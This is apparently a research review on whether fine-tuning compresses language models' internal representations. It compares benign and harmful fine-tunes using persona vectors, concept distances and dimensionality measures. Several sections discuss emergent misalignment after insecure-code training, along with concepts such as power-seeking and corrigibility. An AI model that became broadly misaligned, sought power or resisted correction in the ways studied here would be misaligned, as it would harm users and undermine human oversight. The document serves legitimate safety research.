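# Does fine-tuning compress a language model's internal representations? Separating generic from task-specific change

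## Fine-tuning, concept vectors and what compression means

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been trained at length. A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems, write code or refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns text into predictions, and so also changes the internal vectors that the model computes when it reads text.

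Those vectors matter because many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions among them, and the different characters a model can play correspond to different positions. After fine-tuning, the vectors sometimes lie closer together or vary along fewer directions. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found fewer directions among the characters of a model trained on insecure code, and take this as a sign that harmful training erodes a model's ability to keep characters distinct. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, found that training on worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems brings the two poles of several safety-related concepts closer together. Such effects can be attributed to a particular kind of training only if ordinary fine-tuning would not have produced them too. Published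 results disagree even on whether fine-tuning brings the vectors together or spreads them out, and "compression" covers several quantities that can move in opposite directions.

### Supervised fine-tuning and LoRA

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer collects prompts x with good answers y and adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the tokens of y a higher probability. Elcock and colleagues write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

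L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ]

The loss is the negative log-probability of each answer token, given the prompt and the preceding answer tokens, averaged over the dataset. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the loss, works out which direction to move each weight to lower it, and moves the weights slightly in those directions.

The formula depends only on output probabilities, so two versions of a model that assign the same probabilities to the training answers have the same loss, even if their internal vectors arrange concepts differently. Changes in that arrangement are by-products of training. The objective in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also depends only on the model's outputs. In RLVR, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, for instance by checking the final number or running unit tests.

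The simplest way to run SFT is to update every weight, which is full-parameter training. For large models this is expensive, and every new task needs its own copy of the whole model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, which is now very common. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, which turns an input vector x into Wx. LoRA leaves W frozen and puts in its place

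W + (α/r)BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, r is far smaller than d or k, and α is a constant. Only A and B change in training. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 32, the matrix W has about 16.8 million entries and A and B together have 262,144, or 1.6 percent as many. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the product BA is zero at the outset and training begins exactly at the original model. The set of all the A and B matrices from one run is an adapter. With r = 4, and adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file that they had to store for a version of GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

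LoRA's low-rank updates do not necessarily confine representations to a few dimensions. At a single matrix, the added term (α/r)BAx always lies in the column space of B, which has at most r dimensions. But the output also includes the original Wx, so it is not confined to that space. A model also has many adapted matrices with nonlinear steps between them, so the change in a vector some layers later need not lie in r dimensions. Whether LoRA training reduces the dimensionality of representations therefore has to be measured.

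It is harder to say how far results from full-parameter training carry over to adapters. Hu and colleagues note that applying LoRA to all weight matrices, and training the small bias terms as well, roughly recovers the expressiveness of full fine-tuning as the rank r rises. But gradient descent may not find the same weights, even if an adapter could reach them. With the usual optimiser, tuning α is also roughly the same as tuning the learning rate, so two adapters of equal rank and different α have in effect been trained at different learning rates. Studies also differ in where they put the adapters. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, while Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, adapted the feed-forward matrices too.

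### Representations, concept directions and persona vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model holds one vector for each token, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A representation is the value of this vector at a given layer and token position. Qwen3-235B, the open-weight model whose internals Costa and Vicente examined, uses vectors with 4,096 entries and has 94 layers, so each token has 94 representations. Individual entries rarely mean anything a person could name, but differences between vectors are easier to interpret.

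A concept direction is a difference of that sort. To find one for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user against the evidence, Elcock and colleagues take pairs of similar texts, one with a sycophantic continuation and one without. They run each text through the model and record the residual stream at the last input token, before the model generates anything. If μ₊ is the mean vector of the sycophantic texts and μ₋ that of the others, the concept direction is μ₊ − μ₋. Averaging over many pairs removes much of what is specific to individual texts. For refusal, they use pairs of prompts instead of pairs of continuations. For each concept and model, they choose the layer at which a linear boundary best separates positive from negative examples in a held-out set. A concept direction therefore depends on the texts, token position and layer used, as well as on the model.

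A persona vector represents one persona or role, with a separate vector for each layer. (The term is also used for the direction of a single trait such as sycophancy, which is a concept direction as defined above.) There are two quite different ways to get a persona vector.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) derives role vectors from answers a model writes in character. The researchers used 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, with five system prompts per role and the same 240 questions for every role, which gave 1,200 answers per role. A second language model judged whether each answer was fully, partly or not at all in character. The researchers discarded answers that were not in character and kept a role if at least ten fully or ten partly in-character answers remained. A role vector is the mean of the residual stream over all tokens of the remaining answers,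 usually at the middle layer, and a role can have separate vectors for full and partial role-play. The researchers then subtracted the mean over all roles and applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In three released chat models, with 377 to 463 vectors each, between 4 and 19 such directions accounted for 70 percent of the variance. Personas therefore already occupy few dimensions in an ordinary chat model, so a low number does not by itself indicate that something is wrong.

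Costa and Vicente take the vector before the model generates any text. Their one-sentence prompt tells the model it is role-playing a persona and describes the persona in a phrase. They record the residual stream at the prompt's final token, at every layer, for 1,000 personas.

The second method has a clear advantage for comparing models before and after fine-tuning because the text is the same for every model, so any difference in the vectors comes from the weights. With answers in character, the difference may come from the text. A fine-tuned model writes differently, perhaps in shorter sentences or with code in the middle of a conversation, and this alone changes its average vectors. The judge may also keep different roles for the two models. However, a vector at the end of a one-sentence prompt reflects how the model processes a description, which is quite different from how it sustains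 a character over a page.

The texts can be longer and still be kept fixed. Lu and colleagues fed the answers of the Gemma 2 27B chat model through its pre-trained version, which is also public, and found almost the same principal components. Liu and colleagues run the same 12,000 prompts and reference answers through every checkpoint (a saved state of the model in training), so that differences between texts aren't mistaken for changes in geometry.

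### Three models instead of two

Suppose that a measure of spread, m, is lower after a fine-tune than before it. Two models are involved, the base model B and the fine-tune of interest F. The trouble with the comparison is that F differs from B in two respects: somebody trained it on particular data with a particular objective, and somebody trained it at all. A third model separates them. This is the benign control C, a fine-tune of the same base model with the same recipe, on data without the feature under study. The change then splits:

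m(F) − m(B) = [m(C) − m(B)] + [m(F) − m(C)]

The first bracket is an estimate of generic change, what fine-tuning does whatever the data. The second is an estimate of the objective-specific change.

An invented example shows how much depends on C. Suppose the total variance of a set of persona vectors is 10 in the base model and 7.5 in the fine-tune of interest, a loss of a quarter. If the variance in the control is 10, the whole loss is due to the data or objective under study. If it is 8, any similar training would have caused four fifths of the loss. If it is 6, the training under study has preserved more spread than ordinary training does, which is the opposite of what the drop from 10 to 7.5 suggested.

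Costa and Vicente use this design to study emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In each of four model families, they compare the base model with one fine-tune on code that contains security flaws and one on matched secure code. They trained all the weights of the two GPT models and used rank-32 LoRA for the two Qwen models. One of their measures, a behavioural one they call robustness, tests how consistently the model answers. They give it the same questionnaire item ten times under the same persona and take the inverse of the average standard deviation of its ratings. Robustness fell by 75 percent on average after training on insecure code and by 60 percent after training on secure code. A comparison with the base model alone would have made the whole 75 percent look like an effect of the harmful data.

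The difference of 15 percentage points has the same sign in all four families, so insecure code does seem to add something, but most of the instability also appeared after benign training. The proportion shared with benign training varies between measures, even in the same models. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o lost 77 percent of its robustness after insecure code and 57 percent after secure code, so most of that effect is shared. The variation between the average answers of different personas rose by 88 percent after insecure code but only 1 percent after secure code, so that effect is almost entirely specific to insecure code. Any claim about a quantity, including a measure of geometry, therefore needs a control on that same quantity.

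A control also has to use the same training settings, because settings that have nothing to do with the data can change a model's geometry. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models from scratch under systematically varied conditions and studied the unembedding matrix, which turns the last internal vector into scores for the next token. Larger batches raised the matrix's effective rank (a count of dimensions, defined below), and weaker weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, lowered it. Neither change consistently improved or worsened performance. The researchers advise comparing such measures only between models with matched training settings. Their evidence concerns pre-training and a weight matrix, and the final-layer representations in the same models varied much less. For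 persona vectors after fine-tuning, matching the settings is therefore an easy precaution that has not yet been shown to be necessary.

A single control model reflects the peculiarities of its dataset and random seed as well as the changes common to all fine-tuning, so estimating the generic change well requires more than one control.

### Measures of spread and of dimensionality

Let x₁, …, xₙ be vectors from one layer, one for each persona or concept, and let x̄ be their mean. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, which are the variances of the vectors along perpendicular axes, starting with the axis of greatest variance. Most measures in use are functions of these eigenvalues.

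Total variance is their sum:

V = λ₁ + λ₂ + … = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

V is exactly half the average squared distance between two members of the set, so it measures spread. It does not depend on the position of the set or on how the variance is divided among the axes. A set that stretches along one axis and shrinks along all the others can keep the same V. Because V depends on scale, a fine-tune that makes every vector in the model 10 percent longer raises V by 21 percent, even though the personas are no more distinct from one another relative to the length of the vectors.

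For a single concept, Elcock and colleagues use the ratio of two distances:

‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after fine-tuning / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before

They call a value below 1 compression. For two points, the square of this ratio is the ratio of total variances, so a ratio of 0.9 corresponds to a 19 percent loss of variance, which matters when comparing percentages between studies. Two points always lie on one line, so the ratio gives no information about dimensionality. It is also the same whether the concept direction stays fixed or rotates by ninety degrees.

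A more serious omission is the scatter of individual texts around the two means. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, who track how post-training changes the internal geometry of repetition and sycophancy, make the point that a distance between class means is large or small only relative to the variability within each class. Their own measure of separation is a version of Fisher's, which in its basic form is

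(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ K⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

with K the average of the two within-class covariance matrices. Along a single axis this is the squared distance between the means in units of the within-class standard deviation. Let the means start 10 apart, with a standard deviation of 2, so that five standard deviations lie between them. In one fine-tuned model the distance is 5 and the standard deviation 1. The distance ratio is 0.5, which looks drastic, and the two classes are as easy to tell apart as they ever were. In another the distance is 9 and the standard deviation 3. The ratio is a mild 0.9, and the separation has dropped from five standard deviations to three.

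To count directions, Costa and Vicente use the participation ratio:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

PR is k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, and close to 1 when one eigenvalue is much larger than the others. It cannot exceed n − 1, because n points around their own mean span at most n − 1 dimensions, which is reason enough to compare models on the same list of personas. Costa and Vicente chose PR because it does not change when all the vectors shift together or when all distances scale by the same factor. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model's default character moves towards a villainous archetype. If all personas moved by the same amount in that direction, PR would not change, so a fall in PR must have some other cause. This argument rules out little more than a uniform shift. Any update that changes the relative sizes of the variances will change PR, and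 a benign update can do this as well as a harmful one. Rotations also leave PR unchanged, so the personas could come to vary along entirely new directions without affecting it.

Effective rank answers much the same question through entropy. Divide each eigenvalue by the total, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ, so that the shares add up to one, and compute

ER = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ )

Like the participation ratio (PR), effective rank equals k when k eigenvalues share the variance equally, and it has the same invariances. Liu and colleagues divide it by the number of dimensions to get a fraction between 0 and 1. They report it beside PR because effective rank is sensitive to the long tail of small eigenvalues, while PR responds mostly to the few large ones. For example, adding ten eigenvalues of 0.1 to a spectrum of 4, 3, 2 and 1 raises total variance by 10 percent, PR by 21 percent and effective rank by 49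 percent. A fine-tune that affected only low-variance directions could therefore change effective rank substantially and PR only slightly.

"Effective rank" also refers to a different calculation. Kulkarni and colleagues follow Roy and Vetterli's 2007 definition, which uses the singular values of a matrix where the formula above uses the eigenvalues of a covariance. For centred data, singular values are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the values more even, so this version gives higher results. For the eigenvalues 4, 3, 2 and 1, it gives 3.88 instead of 3.60. Effective ranks from two papers are comparable only if both use the same definition. It also matters whether they were computed on a set of persona vectors, the tokens of a general text or a weight matrix.

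The last common measure is the mean cosine similarity, the average over all pairs of

cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) = xᵢ·xⱼ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖)

A high mean cosine means that the vectors point in nearly the same direction from the origin. Adding the same vector to all of them can produce this without changing their positions relative to each other. For example, four vectors of length 1 on the arms of a cross in a plane have a mean cosine of −0.33. Adding the same vector of length 10, perpendicular to the plane, to all four raises the mean cosine to 0.99 but leaves the distances between them, and therefore V, PR and ER, unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore compute cosines both before and after centring (subtracting the mean vector).

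Centring removes the false alarm but makes the mean cosine nearly uninformative. Centred vectors sum to zero, so if they have equal length, their mean cosine is always −1/(n − 1), however they are arranged. Only differences in length can change it. Squaring the cosines before averaging solves this problem. With equal lengths, the mean squared cosine, including each vector's pairing with itself, is exactly 1/PR, so it carries the same information as the participation ratio. The penalty that Liu and colleagues add to the training loss to keep representations diverse uses squared cosines of centred vectors.

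### A worked example

Suppose a set of persona vectors varies along four axes, with variances 4, 3, 2 and 1. The total variance is 10 and the squared variances add up to 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30, so the participation ratio is 10²/30, or about 3.33. The axes' shares of the variance are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of these shares is about 1.28, so the effective rank is exp(1.28), or about 3.60. The variance is spread fairly evenly across the four axes. The table gives these values and the values after each of three changes that fine-tuning might make to the set.

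| Change | Eigenvalues | Total variance | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 3.33 | 3.60 |
| All distances halved | 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 3.60 |
| Longest axis stretched to twice its length | 16, 3, 2, 1 | 22 | 1.79 | 2.37 |
| All axes made equal | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Halving the distances divides every variance by four, so the total variance falls by three quarters, but the participation ratio does not change. Stretching the longest axis more than doubles the total variance and almost halves the participation ratio. The personas are then much further apart on average, but they differ mostly along a single line. In the last row, the total variance falls by 60 percent while the participation ratio rises to four, its maximum.

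A set of vectors can therefore shrink while its dimensionality rises, or grow while its dimensionality falls. One paper may report compression as Elcock and colleagues define it, a shorter distance, while another reports no compression as Costa and Vicente define it, a loss of effective directions, and both may be right about the same model. In practice, two measures can still be closely related. Kulkarni and colleagues found a monotonic but nonlinear relation between effective rank and mean cosine in the unembedding matrices of their 108 models, so the cosine added little information beyond the effective rank. This is an empirical result, and the arithmetic does not guarantee that it holds for other matrices.

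### The 2020 meaning of representational collapse

*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020), which predates these experiments, used "collapse" to mean that representations useful for many tasks degrade during fine-tuning. The term did not at first refer to variance. In the paper's account, a pre-trained model holds a wide range of information, and fine-tuning leaves only the part that the immediate task needs.

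They measured this by probing. They rejected the distance between old and new representations as a measure because adding a constant to every vector changes the distance but leaves the information intact. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of film reviews, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top of its representations for each of six other language tasks. The better the linear layer does, the more generally useful information the representations still contain. On all six tasks, ordinary fine-tuning left worse representations than methods that limit how much the model changes, and one of their own two methods did best on each task.

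This is a different claim from a fall in spread or effective dimensionality. If all the distances in a set of vectors are halved, a linear layer with doubled weights and a suitably adjusted constant gives exactly the same predictions. Total variance has dropped by 75 percent, but there is no representational collapse in the 2020 sense. Conversely, if a fine-tune overwrote useful distinctions with noise of the same variance along the same axes, every measure in the table would stay the same, but the probe would fail. Low dimensionality is not reliable evidence of damage either. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model whose unembedding matrix fell to a very low effective rank without its loss getting worse.

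Later authors have used the term more broadly. Liu and colleagues apply "representation collapse" to almost any growing concentration, including lower effective rank, higher cosine similarity and overconfident predictions, and they treat the harm to later learning as a hypothesis to be tested against those measures. "Neural collapse", which they cite as related, is a different phenomenon. Late in the training of a classifier, the examples of each class cluster around their mean, while the class means spread out evenly across as many dimensions as they can.

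Aghajanyan and colleagues examined only benign fine-tuning, on standard tasks such as sentiment and paraphrase. They attributed the degradation to the ordinary gradient-descent procedure rather than to the data, which is the one way this older work bears on the question of generic change.

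## Mathematics and code training: distances between alignment concepts

Solving equations and writing programs have little to do with refusing harmful requests or flattering a user. If training on such tasks still brings the two poles of these concepts closer together, the change is a good candidate for the generic part of fine-tuning's effect. Elcock and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published an experiment of this kind in July 2026. They wanted to know how much of a chat model's existing alignment survives training on a new task, so they trained no model on harmful data. Their fine-tunes are all benign controls in the decomposition above, so the results provide an estimate of the generic change, m(C) − m(B), but not of what harmful data would add to it.

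The researchers trained four instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B) on either MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions, or TACO, a set of programming problems with unit tests. They updated all the weights in every run, so the study has no LoRA results. They used only one random seed for each combination of model, method and dataset.

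### Three training methods

Plain SFT trained the models on the reference solutions. A second method, KL-SFT, adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

L(θ) = L_SFT(θ) + β E[ D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

Here π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their next-token distributions. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as the trained model assigns more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the frozen copy. With β = 0 the method is ordinary SFT. The researchers tried β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5. The penalty, like the SFT loss, depends only on output probabilities, so it does not directly constrain any internal distance.

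The RLVR runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to each problem and a program scores them, giving 1 or 0 for MATH and the fraction of tests passed for TACO. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. If 4 of the 16 answers to a MATH problem are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of answers with negative ones, with a limit on how much a single update can gain from any one answer. If all 16 answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. GRPO therefore reweights answers that the model already writes, whereas SFT pulls it towards solutions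 that somebody else wrote. The GRPO runs also used a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.005).

### How far behaviour moved

The researchers tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, toxicity and instruction following, in four models and averaged each of the 60 results over the two training tasks. SFT moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points in either direction, and RLVR by 1.53. The changes after SFT ranged from −26.00 to +18.44 points, with 28 increases and 30 decreases. SFT on these tasks therefore changed alignment without consistently worsening it. The averages may understate the changes, because a score that rises by six points after MATH and falls by six after TACO counts as unchanged.

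A noisy benchmark can miss a real change, so Elcock and colleagues use an equivalence test. They call a score equivalent to the baseline only if the data rule out both a rise and a fall of more than 5 points. After RLVR, 47 of the 60 combinations passed this test, 3 had shifted and 10 were indeterminate. After SFT, 32 passed, 18 had shifted and 10 were indeterminate. All three RLVR shifts occurred in Llama3.1-8B. The test accounts for the limited number of benchmark questions but not for differences between training runs, because each run used only one seed.

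The KL sweep used Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, and kept the two tasks and the components of each benchmark separate, which gives 112 combinations.

| KL coefficient β | Mean absolute drift (points) | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The strongest penalty halved the drift. It moved scores back towards the baseline whether SFT had made them better or worse, as expected, because the penalty measures only how far the model has moved from its starting point.

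### What happened to the distances

The representation test covers seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotyping, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness (what the model claims about its own nature), power-seeking, and coordination with other AI systems. For each concept, the researchers computed the distance ratio described earlier, which is the distance after training divided by the distance before.

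SFT brought the poles of several concepts closer together. Refusal and power-seeking were among the most affected, while stereotyping and coordination changed less. RLVR changed the distances little. The researchers plot the ratios by concept, model and task, but give no numbers for plain SFT, RLVR or TACO. The only two values they state are for refusal in Qwen2.5-3B after KL-SFT on MATH, where the ratio was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and 0.92 at higher β. Squared distance, which is comparable to total variance, therefore fell by 24 and 15 percent.

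The claim that "RLVR preserves alignment" in behaviour rests on an equivalence test with a stated margin, which 47 of 60 scores passed. That test was not applied to the distance ratios, so for them the claim means only that the plotted points lie near 1. There is no stated margin for the ratios, and there are no repeated runs to show how much a ratio varies by chance.

If training on MATH and on TACO compresses the same concepts, the cause must be something common to both. SFT itself is the obvious candidate, but both datasets also consist of formal solutions to technical problems, with no conversation, no requests to refuse and no users to please. A model might lose some of the distance between its refusal poles after any SFT, or only after SFT on text that never calls for a refusal. Training on ordinary chat or on fiction would help distinguish these possibilities.

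The selectivity of the effect is also informative, because a contraction of the whole space would have affected stereotyping and coordination as much as refusal, at least if all three had been measured at the same layer. However, the researchers did not measure them all at the same layer, which matters for this comparison.

### Do the distances track behaviour?

Across trained checkpoints, Elcock and colleagues correlated the change in each distance with the change in the matching behaviour. All seven correlations remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

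| Concept | SFT's effect on distance, as described | Correlation with behaviour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | among the most changed | +0.81 | +0.54 to +0.92 |
| Power-seeking | among the most changed | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Stereotyping | comparatively stable | +0.69 | +0.38 to +0.88 |
| Coordination | comparatively stable | +0.57 | +0.19 to +0.82 |
| Self-awareness | not singled out | +0.81 | +0.60 to +0.93 |
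| Sycophancy | not singled out | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Corrigibility | not singled out | +0.65 | +0.29 to +0.85 |

The correlations are high, but their intervals are probably too narrow. The widths correspond to about 20 independent points per concept, but the points come from only four starting models, so they cannot all be independent. If there were only eight independent points, one for each pairing of model and task, the intervals for coordination, corrigibility and stereotyping would include zero, while those for refusal, self-awareness, sycophancy and power-seeking would still exclude it.

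Pooling the training methods can also produce a misleading correlation. SFT changes both behaviour and distances a good deal, while RLVR changes both only a little. Two such clusters produce a high correlation even if distance has no relation to behaviour within each cluster. The correlations are therefore compatible with compression causing the behavioural change, but equally with both growing as the model moves further from its starting point. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy, changed early in training and then partly recovered while the representations kept moving further from those of the starting model, which gives some reason for caution in interpreting the correlations.

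The negative correlations are also hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that the extracted direction may encode the absence of the behaviour, or that the behavioural metric may be inverted. An inverted direction cannot explain a negative correlation with a distance, because swapping the positive and negative texts reverses μ₊ − μ₋ without changing its length. An inverted metric could explain it, but for some metrics it is unclear whether higher or lower scores are better. For instance, the paper defines corrigibility as accepting modification, but its list of benchmarks marks a lower acceptance rate as preferable. If a higher power-seeking score is in fact better, the models whose poles moved closest together improved most, so compression is not a sign of damage there.

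### What else could lower the ratio

A distance ratio, like total variance, depends on scale. If training made every vector at some layer 13 percent shorter, every concept at that layer would have a ratio of 0.87, the same ratio as refusal above.

Such a change of scale might make very little difference to the model. In most current transformers, each layer normalises its input before using it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out that the forward computation then depends far more on the direction of the residual stream than on its magnitude. A study can rule out a change of scale by reporting the average length of the vectors before and after training, or by dividing the distances by that length. Elcock and colleagues do neither. They also did not measure distances between concepts unrelated to alignment, which would have revealed any general contraction.

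They also do not report the scatter of texts around each mean, so their ratios cannot establish the loss of separability they describe. *DataShield* (2026), a study of how benign instruction data weakens safety, found harmful and harmless prompts still clearly separable after benign fine-tuning. The harmful prompts scored slightly higher than before along a direction for perceived harmfulness. The model had become less safe because it was more inclined to comply, not because it could no longer recognise harm. This evidence comes partly from a low-dimensional projection and includes no distance ratio, so it does not contradict the result for refusal. But given this evidence, it is risky to infer from a ratio of 0.87 that a model distinguishes harmful requests less well.

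Differences between concepts could also come from the choice of layer. Elcock and colleagues measured each concept at the layer with the best linear separation. This is better than choosing the layer with the largest compression, which would have guaranteed a striking result, but it means that different concepts can be measured at different depths, and SFT does not affect all depths equally. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared base and fine-tuned models using CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way up to rotation and overall scale. In OLMo2-32B, the score stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, so SFT had barely changed the arrangement in most of the network. A concept measured at a shallow layer could therefore look stable, and one measured at a deep layer compressed, even if SFT affected both concepts equally.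 Measuring all seven concepts at several common layers would show whether this had happened, and whether the separation had shrunk or only moved to another layer.

### Angles, norms and a benign control

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) avoid the problem of scale by measuring angles, which do not depend on vector length. Most of their experiments concern reward models, which are language models with the output layer replaced by one that gives each answer a single score. They trained two such models, based on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to prefer harmful medical or financial advice, using 1,000 pairs of answers each time. Their benign control learned to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers. They measured the average angle between the representations of sound and harmful answers to the same question, at the last token in the final layer.

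| Reward model (LoRA, rank 32) | Before | Benign control | Harmful medical | Harmful financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on Llama-3.1-8B | 27.6° | 4.0° | 3.6° | 4.0° |
| Based on Qwen3-8B | 31.3° | 8.0° | 11.8° | 11.7° |

Politeness training reduced the angle almost exactly as much as harmful-advice training in the Llama model, and more in the Qwen model. After full-parameter training of the Llama model, the angle was about 3.5° for both the control and the medical fine-tune. The average length of the Llama model's vectors stayed at about 146, so the compression was a real change in geometry. At constant length, reducing the angle between two vectors from 27.6° to 4.0° reduces the distance between them to about a seventh of its original value.

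This is strong evidence for generic compression in reward models, though nearly all configurations are single runs. It may not apply to ordinary SFT, because a reward model's score depends only on the last token's vector, so the training loss acts directly where Puri and Prakash measured the angle. When they averaged over all tokens of the answer, the angle in the Llama model fell only from 28.9° to between 22° and 24°.

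They also applied SFT to the corresponding chat models, using LoRA adapters and only the harmful answers. The angle fell from 19.0° to 8–9° in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 18.9° to 16.8–18.3° in Qwen3-8B. If lengths had stayed constant, the distances would have fallen to 42–48 percent of their original value in the Llama model and to 89–97 percent in the Qwen model. LoRA training can therefore compress representations too, but the amount varies greatly between models. These runs cannot show how much of the compression was generic, because they had no benign control and trained the models directly against the distinction that shrank, the one between sound and harmful advice.

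Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on both answers in a pair and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, had the opposite effect. On the same 1,000 pairs and with the same LoRA settings, it widened the angle from 19.0° to between 51.0° and 56.4° in the Llama model, and from 18.9° to between 25.5° and 26.8° in the Qwen model. Fine-tuning therefore does not always cause compression, and changing the loss can reverse the effect even on the same pairs.

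### Why RLVR left the distances alone

In Elcock and colleagues' runs, the amount of training differed along with the method, so the results don't establish that reinforcement learning protects the geometry of concepts. On MATH, SFT took 351 steps with a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and RLVR took 150 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶. On TACO, SFT took 420 steps at 1 × 10⁻⁵, and RLVR took 200 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶. The researchers matched the quantity of training data but not the size of the resulting change, so SFT may have compressed more simply because it changed the models more.

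Work on forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on a new task, gives some support to this reading. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. In a small image classifier, this relationship was the same for SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT on data distilled from a reinforcement-learning run also matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between new and old skills, so the trade-off depended on the distribution the model learned rather than on the algorithm. If concept distances behave similarly, RLVR's advantage comes from staying close to the starting model, and SFT on the model's own correct answers should share it. The partial recovery of the refusal ratio under a stronger KL penalty fits this account, although this result covers only one concept in one model.

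The training method may still matter apart from the size of the change. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) treats SFT and reinforcement learning as minimising the KL divergence in opposite directions. In its simulations with simple distributions, SFT could forget less when the starting model had a single mode, but reinforcement learning preserved old behaviour better when it had several, which is probably closer to a language model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compares models' internal features before and after training. SFT introduced many new features and suppressed many old ones, while reinforcement learning made limited changes and kept most of the original features. That agrees with the distance results, but a count of new and lost features does not measure the distance between a concept's poles, and neither quantity determines how RLVR affects effective rank. Comparing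 concept distances in SFT and RLVR runs stopped at the same KL divergence from a common starting model would show whether the method has an effect beyond the size of the change.

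## Insecure and secure code: how many dimensions personas occupy

Costa and Vicente compared the effects of harmful data and matched harmless data on the same geometric measure, which none of the SFT experiments described so far did. They studied 1,000 personas in one large model. After training on insecure code, the personas varied along slightly fewer directions at the model's final layer. Training on secure code produced a drop about a third as large.

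### The persona-model collapse hypothesis

Persona reweighting is a common explanation of emergent misalignment. In pre-training, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, and later training makes a helpful assistant the default. Code with hidden security flaws is more typical of a malicious character than of a competent assistant, so fine-tuning on it makes the model more likely to act like a malicious character. On this account, fine-tuning changes only which characters the model tends to play, and it can still play all of them as well as before.

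Costa and Vicente suggest that training on insecure code also damages a model's learned ability to simulate characters, tell them apart and keep each one consistent. They call this ability the "persona model" and the damage "persona-model collapse". The two explanations are compatible, since a model could come to favour villains and also get worse at playing any character.

In an early version of their paper, which had only behavioural tests, they predicted that prompts for different personas would produce increasingly similar activations if the model had become worse at telling characters apart. They suggested testing this by measuring distances between the activations, or by training a classifier to identify the persona from them. The participation ratio they later measured tests a different prediction, because it counts directions and does not measure distances.

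There is good causal evidence that emergent misalignment uses structure the model already has, as reweighting requires. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct under prompts that described the same speaker as reckless or as careful. The differences lay along a few directions that were largely shared across four unrelated subjects, and Nadaf found these directions before any harmful training. Removing them from the residual stream throughout a harmful fine-tune lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. However, the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task, and the evidence comes from a single model. It suggests that a model can become misaligned without persona-model collapse, but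 does not rule out that collapse occurs.

### The two datasets and the recipe

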